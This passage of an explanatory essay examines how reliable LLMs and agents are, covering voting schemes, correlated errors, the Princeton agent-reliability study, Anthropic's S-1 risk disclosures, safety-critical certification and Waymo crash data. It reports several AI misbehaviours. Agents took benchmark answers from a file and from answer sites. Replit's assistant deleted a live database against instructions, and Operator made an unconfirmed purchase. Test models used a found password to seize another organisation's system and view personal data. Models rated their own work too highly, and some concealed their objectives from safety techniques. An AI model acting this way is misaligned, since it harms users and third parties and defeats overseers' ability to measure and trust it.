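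It then keeps collecting responses until one answer has k more votes than any other. The effect of this rule is simplest to see with one right answer, which gets each vote with probability p, and one wrong answer. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping the two kinds of vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and the winning sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability

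p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

The rule raises the odds of a correct answer to the power k. If a single response is wrong once in 1,000 times, the odds that it is correct are 999 to 1, and requiring a lead of three votes (k = 3) raises them to almost a billion to 1. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%, whereas without voting the system would make about 1,050 mistakes. If a single response were wrong once in 100 times, a lead of three votes would give only a 34% chance of a perfect run, but a lead of four would give 99%.

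MAKER used a lead of k = 3 and solved the puzzle without error. It needed at least three responses per move, so more than three million in total. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required grows only slightly faster than the number of steps, because k needs to grow only with the logarithm of that number. But if each call had to make several moves, the computation would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call, because long answers rarely match exactly.

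The experiment shows that a random component with a modest error rate can carry out a very long procedure perfectly. It doesn't show that the method would work for a medical diagnosis. People supplied the strategy and divided the task into identical small steps, each with one right answer that a program could compare letter by letter. A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle, as the team acknowledges. In a preliminary test, a version of the system that divided up problems itself solved all its five-digit multiplications and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Multiplication still has exact answers, and nobody has shown how to divide most professional work into small steps that do.

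### When voters make the same mistake

One move in MAKER's run, number 10,241, took 18 rounds of voting. The smallest disk available to move was disk 2, on top of a tall stack. In some responses, the model read the stack upside down, mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, and put disk 13 on that stack, which is illegal. Two of these responses described the new position differently, so their votes counted separately. The vote would have been closer if they had matched. Across the run, the first two responses to a step were both wrong more often than would be expected if errors were independent, especially when the software repaired badly formatted responses instead of discarding them.

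Shared errors limit how much voting can help. Suppose a model always fails on 5% of questions and makes occasional random errors on the rest, so that it is right 90% of the time overall. Five votes raise its accuracy to about 94.9%, and no number of votes can raise it above 95%. The tasks that GPT-5 failed in every attempt are like that 5%. Sinha and colleagues also tried voting on their running totals with Gemma3-12B, a small Google model, but it helped only slightly. Using the same number of tokens to write out the reasoning helped much more.

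An obvious remedy is to use voters built by different people. Software engineers tried this with ordinary programs, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Working from one specification, programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Across a million test cases, most versions were very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, far more than independent failures would produce. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Conventional software of this kind is deterministic, yet the failures were still correlated.

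LLMs from different companies share errors too. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 chose the same wrong option. Some of this agreement came from errors in the test's answer key rather than errors by the models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap most between models from the same developer or with the same design, and between the more accurate models. Buying several of the best models, even from different suppliers, may therefore add less protection than expected.

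In the most recent measurement, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weak voters alone hardly explain this result, since 15 independent voters that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but nothing in the votes showed which one.

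Voting with a single model only helps if its answers vary. Exact greedy runs always give the same answer, so voting leaves a model that is right 90% of the time at 90%. MAKER took its first vote on each move at temperature 0 and the others at 0.1. If it had taken them all from identical greedy runs with an error rate of one in 1,000, the votes would have been unanimous on every move, including the roughly 1,050 it got wrong.

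Different fixed seeds provide that variety even on a deterministic engine. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, which could also correct errors caused by a particular wording. Either kind of variation helps only where the wrong answers differ from one another and the right one recurs. The votes in MAKER met this condition so well that the system is consistent without being deterministic. Every successful run produces the same 1,048,575 moves, although the model draws most of its votes at random.

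## How reliable agents are, and what their makers admit

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, a program could check letter by letter whether two answers matched. An agent that books flights or searches the web rarely has such a check, so the simplest way to measure how consistently it works is to give it the same task several times. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this with 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Their study is close to a direct test of step 2 of the argument against LLMs, that their errors are unpredictable.

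They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that an assistant answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. People typically get more than 90% of them right. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline, changing bookings and issuing refunds under the airline's rules. A program then checks whether the final booking database is correct. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the remaining 26.

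Every agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the instructions, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed details that should not matter, such as the names of data fields or the format of dates. They set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it, so variation in those models probably came from numerical noise. Reasoning models kept their default settings. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another model, GPT-4o, judged from the record whether the agent had broken any rules and how badly.

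### Five runs of one task

The team measured consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which are recurring concerns in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Predictability here means only whether an agent's stated confidence shows when it will fail. Safety covers how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

If an agent succeeds in a fraction p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)^2. An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)^2 = 0.36.

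| Successes in five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical requests. The agent scores only 0.04 for consistency. If approval was the right decision, a benchmark that ran the task once would more likely than not have recorded a success.

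The outcome consistency score counts repeated failure the same as repeated success. On the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the study's results, the least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80, presumably because it failed most tasks every time.

Pass@k and pass^k also depend on how often an agent succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k do. Suppose agent A has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, independent of its other attempts, while agent B always completes the same 80% of tasks and never completes the rest.

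| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.2^5 = 99.97% | 80% |
| pass^5 | 0.8^5 = 33% | 80% |

Programmers who can test five attempts and keep one that passes would choose A. An airline would choose B, because every attempt goes to a customer, and staff can learn which requests to handle themselves. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear gap between pass@5 and pass^5 in all the models they tested, so real agents resemble A to some degree.

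A fully deterministic agent is necessarily like B. Its pass@5 and pass^5 both equal its accuracy, which determinism need not improve. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. If the top-ranked agent repeated itself exactly, its consistency would rise from 0.82 to 1 and its overall score from 0.87 to about 0.93. On GAIA, even a deterministic agent might not repeat itself exactly, because websites change between runs.

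Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government, describes how ten journalists asked New York City's official chatbot the same question and got differing, incorrect answers. A deterministic chatbot would have given all ten the same answer if they had typed the same words, but that answer could still have been wrong.

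### What improved and what did not

The table shows the lowest and highest leaderboard scores, where 1 is best, and the trend Rabanser and colleagues describe across model generations.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same outcome in every run | 0.55 | 0.87 | Little change |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 | Little change |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 | Little change |
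| Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 | Little change |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 | Near the maximum |
| Accuracy kept when data formats change | 0.82 | 1.00 | Near the maximum |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.76 | 0.96 | Modest gains |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 | Clear gains |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Tasks without a broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 | Clear gains |

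Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low in every model. An agent would score 0.87 on this measure if four fifths of its tasks always ended the same way and each of the others came out differently in one run of five. That would be poor for an agent issuing refunds but tolerable for one drafting memos. The agents mostly chose similar kinds of action each time but took them in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Costs also varied, with scores that correspond to a typical spread of about 20% to 40% around the average cost of a task.

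Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so its runs differ more. If they are right, building bigger models alone won't make agents behave consistently from run to run.

Oddly, agents coped well with technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, but some lost much of their accuracy when the same request was reworded. Most of the leading models handled the rewording well on τ-bench, but several did not on GAIA. This may be because an agent that slightly misreads a question can run an entirely different web search, whereas an airline's booking tools allow few alternative actions. A deterministic model would have the same weakness, as the tests of greedy decoding on reworded questions showed.

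### Knowing how often, but not when

Calibration improved more clearly than almost anything else, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. But a well-calibrated agent can still give no useful warning. If it completes 70% of its tasks and states 70% confidence on each, its confidence matches its success rate, but users can't use it to tell which results to check.

Discrimination is the chance that a task the agent completed got a higher confidence rating than a task it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose an agent completes 800 of 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer has time to check the 200 results with the lowest confidence. With perfect discrimination, those are the 200 failures. At 0.5, the reviewer can expect to find only 40 of them.

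The most accurate agent on the leaderboard completed 80.0% of tasks and scored 0.54 for discrimination, the joint lowest of the 15. Its calibration score was 0.80, no better than an agent would get by completing 80% of tasks and reporting complete certainty every time.

The same problem affects the team's overall measure of predictability, the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The agent that always claims certainty would score 0.80, and the most accurate real agent scored 0.81. So this part of the reliability score can rise with accuracy alone, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. The slow growth of the overall score is therefore more telling, since better accuracy should have been raising it.

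These results count both for and against step 2 of the argument. Newer models are better at estimating how often they will fail, which makes failure in general easier to foresee. But on open-ended work they are no better at identifying which tasks they will fail, and an agent would need to do that to abstain at the right moment.

### Rare but costly failures

Newer models also broke fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violations involved wrong amounts of money, such as an incorrect charge or refund, and severe violations were rare.

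Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity, which runs from 0.25 for minor harm to 1 for serious harm, and subtracting the result from 1. An agent that did serious harm in 1% of its tasks would still score 0.99. They keep safety out of the overall score because averaging would hide the failures that matter most.

The team says its tests could have exposed the weaknesses behind two real failures before the products were released. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the required confirmation. The team's claim is made in hindsight, since nobody ran the tests on those products at the time.

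### How far to trust the scores

Agents' overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while their accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton University found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors.

Reliability lags behind accuracy, though by less than the raw scores suggest. Between the least and most accurate agents on the leaderboard, accuracy rises from 16.7% to 80.0%, while reliability rises only from 0.69 to 0.85. But the less accurate agent already scored 0.92 for robustness, so its reliability score had much less room to rise. Between the same two agents, the failure rate falls by about three quarters, and the gap to a perfect reliability score falls by about half.

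The team corrected its main consistency score after the first draft. The original formula overestimated the spread between runs, so every task without a unanimous result scored 0, even if four of its five runs succeeded. Four outside readers noticed the error. The old scores can still be read as the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same result. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported in *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, that these scores ranged from 30% to 75% across the draft's 14 models.

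The corrected score has its own, smaller bias. An agent that succeeds at a task exactly half the time should score 0 on it, but with only five runs, chance raises the average score to 0.20. The published figures therefore make agents look somewhat more consistent than they are.

The draft's set-up for GAIA was also flawed. Agents could open a file that contained the right answers and could tell from a folder's name which benchmark they were taking. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website that hosts the answers. The team fixed these problems before the final version.

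Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and 26 airline tasks are very few. The team also tried only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results) per benchmark, and a different one might change the scores considerably. The safety judgments come from GPT-4o, an old and fallible model.

### Newer models on real work

The three companies have since released more capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested some of them on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe tasks the group does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grade the results by the standard they expect of people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra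 did best, with an average of 65%.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models, including two newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability.

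Hong's test measures the quality of finished work, not how much the results would vary if a model repeated the same task. The graders were also judging models that might replace them, which could have biased their grades. The models rated their own output above better work by people, which fits the Princeton results well because it is another way models fail to detect their own failures.

Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes after early access to the model that its weak spots are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, and the same model gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions in Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. It still makes simple errors, though they may have become rare in the kind of work Mollick gave it.

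### What companies concede

Step 3 of the argument requires companies to admit that nobody has a method for bounding their models' errors. Admitting that the models make mistakes is not enough, because a company can do that and still claim to know how many mistakes they make and how bad those mistakes can get.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude display notices that they can make mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, in which people raised unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

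Anthropic went much further in October 2026, when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company submits to the US financial regulator before it first sells shares to the public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counts 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing. SpaceX, a rival, used 38 pages to describe its risks.

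A company has to disclose what could hurt its investors, and its lawyers have good reason to include remote possibilities. A risk factor is therefore weak evidence of how likely a problem is, though it is better evidence of what the company isn't prepared to promise.

Much of Anthropic's IPO filing deals with the fact that errors occur. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the company warns of lawsuits over harm from its models' outputs and from autonomous agents. The company adds that the law has not settled whether AI is a product or a service, which could affect how much it has to pay. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "are incomplete" and "may fail to operate as intended", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

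A few passages come closer to the stronger admission. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and the company writes that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this and a warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's statement that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

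These statements about assurance support step 3, though Anthropic describes what may happen rather than what already has. They don't support step 6, because a model that gave the same output every time could conceal its objectives just as well, and testers would be no closer to finding out.

The filing also describes a case where a safeguard meant to limit damage failed. During cybersecurity tests with an outside partner, someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Four models reached real computer systems, in sessions that lasted between 10 and 34 hours. One of them, working on an impossible task, found a stored password, took control of another organisation's system and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic said in the filing that it had found no sign of the models trying to escape human oversight. The open internet connection contributed as much to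 the severity of the failure as the models did.

In early 2026 Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Nolan recounts, and the Department of War designated the company a national security risk. Refusing had consequences for Anthropic that a warning in a risk section does not. But the refusal also covered mass domestic surveillance, which people object to for reasons well beyond error rates, so as a whole it can't be taken as a judgment about reliability.

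### No method, or no definition

*An AI Odyssey, Part 1* quotes an unnamed person, whom it describes as a leading researcher, as saying that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" which "in a purely technical way we have not solved". If we take the remark at face value, the speaker concedes step 3, but it is unclear whether they mean that single answers are unpredictable or that the overall rate and severity of a model's failures are.

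Rabanser and colleagues write, more specifically, that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, "or even a good definition of reliability". They are critics from outside the industry, so this is not an admission, but their longer paper supports the claim with a reason anyone can check.

Engineers need to know what counts as a failure, which demands the system will face, and under what conditions it will run before they can state its reliability as a probability of working without failure. Rabanser and colleagues argue that all three are unclear for agents. An agent might reach the right result by an unsafe route, for instance by changing the correct booking without checking who was asking. Users can send it any request, and it may encounter web pages and tools that its designers never listed. The software and data around it also keep changing.

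This explains the lack of a bound better than randomness does. A failure rate is the share of a set of requests that an agent gets wrong, and a general-purpose agent has no fixed set of requests. Making the agent deterministic would not reduce any of the three gaps, but giving it a narrower job would help with all of them. If an agent only changes flights, using six tools and a written policy, it is fairly clear what counts as a failure, and its owner can sample the range of requests it receives.

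Rabanser and colleagues don't think the gaps are permanent. They point out that software engineers counted defects and estimated failure rates before they had a formal theory of reliability, and they present their own scores as a similar first step.

### Human review and better models

Developers say a person should stay in charge of sensitive work. Anthropic sells a version of Claude to financial advisers, and Almazora reports Anthropic's position that people must still review and approve investment recommendations, client messages and other regulated activities. It recommends a plan that includes audit logs, so that firms have a record of what happened.

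This answer lets a developer accept step 3 and still resist step 5, because the adviser who reads the recommendation before a client does can supply any bound that is needed. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a reviewer can make up for an unreliable model, and they credit this for the wide use of coding assistants. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for one.

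How well review protects against errors then depends on the reviewer. Because an agent's confidence only weakly separates its right results from its wrong ones, the reviewer can't safely skip the results the agent is confident about, and checking may use up much of the time the agent saves. Review also doesn't help people who want agents to act alone, as the airline agent in τ-bench does.

Another defence is that the problem will disappear as models improve, because an agent that always succeeds is automatically consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current agents are far from always succeeding, and that researchers keep moving on to harder tasks. Until agents reach that point, two with equal accuracy can differ greatly in how safe they are to use, as agents A and B do.

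Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an agent working autonomously in high-stakes settings would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of its failures stopped mattering. In their submission to the government, the Princeton University researchers write that no current agent comes close. They don't believe the recent trend will continue in a straight line, which would make agents perfectly reliable in about three years, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

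On that assumption, agents are still far from the target range. The most accurate agent in the study failed one task in five. Reaching one failure in 1,000 would take a 200-fold reduction, or a little more than two tenfold cuts, and reaching one in 100,000 would take a little more than four. Both the target range and the assumption that each tenfold cut is equally hard are the team's judgments, not results of its experiments. An agent with a narrower job than GAIA's might start much closer to the target.

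## Why very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate

Rabanser and colleagues suggest success rates of up to 99.999% for autonomous high-stakes work. An agent at that rate would still fail once in 100,000 tasks. Regulators limit the worst failures of an aircraft's systems to one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone cannot show that a new system meets such a limit, and making the system deterministic does not shorten the testing needed.

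### Where the targets come from

Regulators based the aviation figure on accident records. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, or four in every 10 million flight hours. To reduce this rate, regulators aimed for less than one accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and allowed each one a hundredth of the total, or 10^-9 per hour. *AMJ25.1309*, an older text from European regulators, describes the same equal split. Sofema (2024), a training company, gives the same limit for Europe's certification standards for large aeroplanes.

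The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, estimate that if a single system on each aircraft just met the limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Each aircraft has many such systems, so the combined chance would be higher.

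Regulators don't always require a calculated probability of failure. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, exempts some evacuation equipment because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate one. The FAA accepts particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. A general-purpose agent poses a similar problem because the requests it receives are open-ended.

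Outside aviation, many industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), with separate figures for systems that act only on demand, such as an emergency shut-off, and systems in frequent or continuous use. The sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs' *Functional Safety in the Process Industry* lists them:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
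|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Rabanser and colleagues summarise SIL 4 as a probability of dangerous failure below 10^-5, which matches neither column. SIL 4 begins just below 10^-4 per demand, so their figure is ten times too strict. A rate just below 10^-5 per hour would only reach SIL 1.

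AI systems come much closer to meeting the on-demand figures. SIL 1 allows almost one dangerous failure in ten demands. The most accurate agent in the Princeton study failed one task in five, and a failed task is not necessarily dangerous.

### How much testing a target takes

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. It then gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians look for the value of p at which a clean record would be just 5% likely:

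(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p trials without a failure.

| Target | Failure-free record needed | Time with one system running nonstop |
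|---|---|---|
| SIL 1, on demand | 30 demands | |
| SIL 4, on demand | 30,000 demands | |
| SIL 1, continuous | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| SIL 4, continuous | 300 million hours | 34,000 years |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

These figures are minimums, because if one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 4.7/p trials instead of 3/p. A system that just meets its target will also usually fail the test. If its true rate is one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands, it has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 demands without one. A system with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance.

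In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued that testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. They considered a computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure per 10 billion hours on average. If they tested one computer, they would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. Testing 10,000 would reduce the wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten computers.

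They also examined the popular shortcut of extrapolating from the bugs that programmers had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs. At ten inputs per second, finding it would take 340,000 years.

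Very low failure rates are easier to demonstrate for systems that seldom act, because testers can feed them inputs much faster than they would receive them in use. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from over a million years for a system with ten inputs per second to 16 days for one with a single input per month. An LLM that a hospital consults a few times a day is closer to the second kind. However, someone also has to decide whether each answer is right, and for an LLM that can take far longer than generating the answer.

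### Why a deterministic program has a failure rate

Software doesn't wear out, and a deterministic program either always handles a given input correctly or always handles it incorrectly. Butler and Finelli concede that, to that extent, software reliability is a meaningless idea. But nobody knows which inputs the program will receive next. They come from weather, pilots and other machines in an order that is random for practical purposes, so the failures are random too.

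The overall failure rate is a sum over all possible inputs:

p = sum of P(x) × f(x)

where P(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. For a deterministic program, f(x) is always 0 or 1. For an LLM that samples its answers, it can be anything in between.

The rule of three depends only on the failure probability, p. Suppose program A always fails on 1% of inputs and never on the rest, while program B has a 1% chance of failing on every input. A tester who tries 300 randomly chosen inputs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure with either program. An assessor would therefore still need the full three billion hours to test a deterministic system.

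Determinism makes it easier to test individual inputs. One run is enough to show how a deterministic program handles a particular emergency, and engineers can replay any failure to find its cause.

With conventional software, an assessor can learn more from each test by reading the code. Suppose a program calculates drug doses with one formula for children and another for adults. Testers can measure how much of the program their tests have run (its coverage) and notice if they never tried the children's formula. They can also read the formula and argue that it will treat a weight of 31 kg the same way as the 30 kg they tested.

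Neither step works well for a neural network. Nearly every prompt passes through the same multiplications and additions, so one test can run almost all of the code and still reveal very little. The model's knowledge is stored in billions of learned numbers, and nobody can read a rule about children's doses from them. An assessor who has seen the right answer to one phrasing has no comparable reason to expect it for another, and the tests with reworded questions showed that models often get the second one wrong. Testing every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 prompts of just 20 tokens.

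Conventional software has a milder form of this problem. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a mechanical engineer can build a part to withstand more stress than it will ever meet, and trust it under normal stress. Software has no such margin, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output. They add that building the same functions in hardware does not help, because the design would be just as complex and could contain the same mistakes.

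### Evidence other than testing

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem through Bayesian statistics, which describes how evidence should change a person's beliefs. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t_0 hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t_0 / (t_0 + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 hours, but only a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. The observer would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it an even chance of surviving another billion.

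An observer with good reasons for confidence could need less testing, so the two researchers examined the reasons engineers usually give. A good track record adds little. If a company's method has produced ten products that all met their goal, an observer with no prior opinion should give the next one a probability of 11/12, or 92%, of meeting its goal. Using several independently written programs helps less than expected because their errors overlap, as in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Mathematical proof can establish a great deal about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, but that description may not match reality. Combining all this evidence helps somewhat but does not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

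DO-178, the aviation industry's software guidance, contains no failure probability for software. Its drafters explained, in a passage that Littlewood and Strigini quote, that no available method gave results they could trust. The guidance instead sets out good practice in development and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini criticized authorities for demanding a very low failure probability and then adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification".

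Passengers accept flight software even though nobody has demonstrated a numerical bound on its errors. Step 4 of the argument against LLMs, that high-stakes uses need such a bound, therefore doesn't match what regulators do. But this does little to support using LLMs there, because flight software comes with requirements, designs and tests that an assessor can trace line by line, and no LLM has an equivalent.

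Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that their message was still valid. Faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, but now the doubt was whether the simulator and the program that checks the results were correct. They also complained that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL shows about the finished system.

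Littlewood and Strigini rejected the idea, often attributed to them, that no software can ever be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. Some other specialists think that measuring design faults with probabilities is infeasible and that demanding such figures invites self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it.

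### What the standards make of neural networks

Neural networks fit these standards poorly. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Chambers, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes a reply from Peter Ladkin, a specialist in safety standards. Ladkin writes that nobody he knows who is working on the next edition of IEC 61508 sees any way for a deep neural network to meet Part 3, which covers software. Many of them were drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how to use "encapsulated" networks in critical systems. Ladkin also sees a problem with ordinary code written by an LLM. Part 3 has over 50 documentation requirements, and an LLM might output a statement that it has met them all, but no one would take that statement seriously.

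According to this one expert's account from July 2025, the difficulty lies in the evidence about how the software was developed. A deterministic network would also lack a specification, and its numbers would be just as unreadable.

Some rules require determinism, as aviation's do for flight software, and the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for reactor computers, according to Rabanser and colleagues. These requirements are sensible for a machine that must react within a fraction of a second. But DO-178's drafters declined to put a failure probability on software, which suggests that determinism had not given them a way to establish one. Determinism may be necessary for some uses, but it doesn't provide the bound on failure rates that step 6 of the argument assumes.

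Operating experience may also help demonstrate a low failure rate. Pepperl+Fuchs describes a component as "proven in use" if a documented investigation shows that evidence from earlier applications is sufficient for the new one. For an LLM, the experience would have to come from the same version doing similar work. If the provider updated the model without notice, experience with the old version would no longer count.

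Chambers suggests that regulators may end up certifying AI by how varied its training data is and how many hours it has run in a simulator without an anomaly. The rule of three also applies to simulator hours, and those hours are evidence of reliability in use only to the extent that the simulator resembles the real world.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars use neural networks to interpret their surroundings, and nobody has proved a bound on those networks' errors. A car never meets exactly the same scene twice, so it hardly matters to a passenger whether the car would respond the same way if it did. Yet driverless cars carry the public in several US cities and now have a substantial safety record.

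Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | People, crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
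| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles on the same types of road, excluding freeways, and give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo also raised the human figure for injuries because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It didn't correct for underreporting in the other two rows.

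A company's report on its own safety needs an outside check. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did one for Waymo using crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates from the official crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's crash rate 68% below that of human drivers, and its injury crash rate 81% below. Smart Cities Dive gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

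The independent result is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Even allowing for chance, that puts Waymo's rate below about 1.6 per million miles, far under the human rate. Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

Some of the advantage may come from where the cars drive and how often they are empty. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars stayed off freeways during the study, while freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in crashes that open airbags is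 about as large as the reduction in injuries, so empty seats probably explain little of the reduction in injuries.

### People as the yardstick

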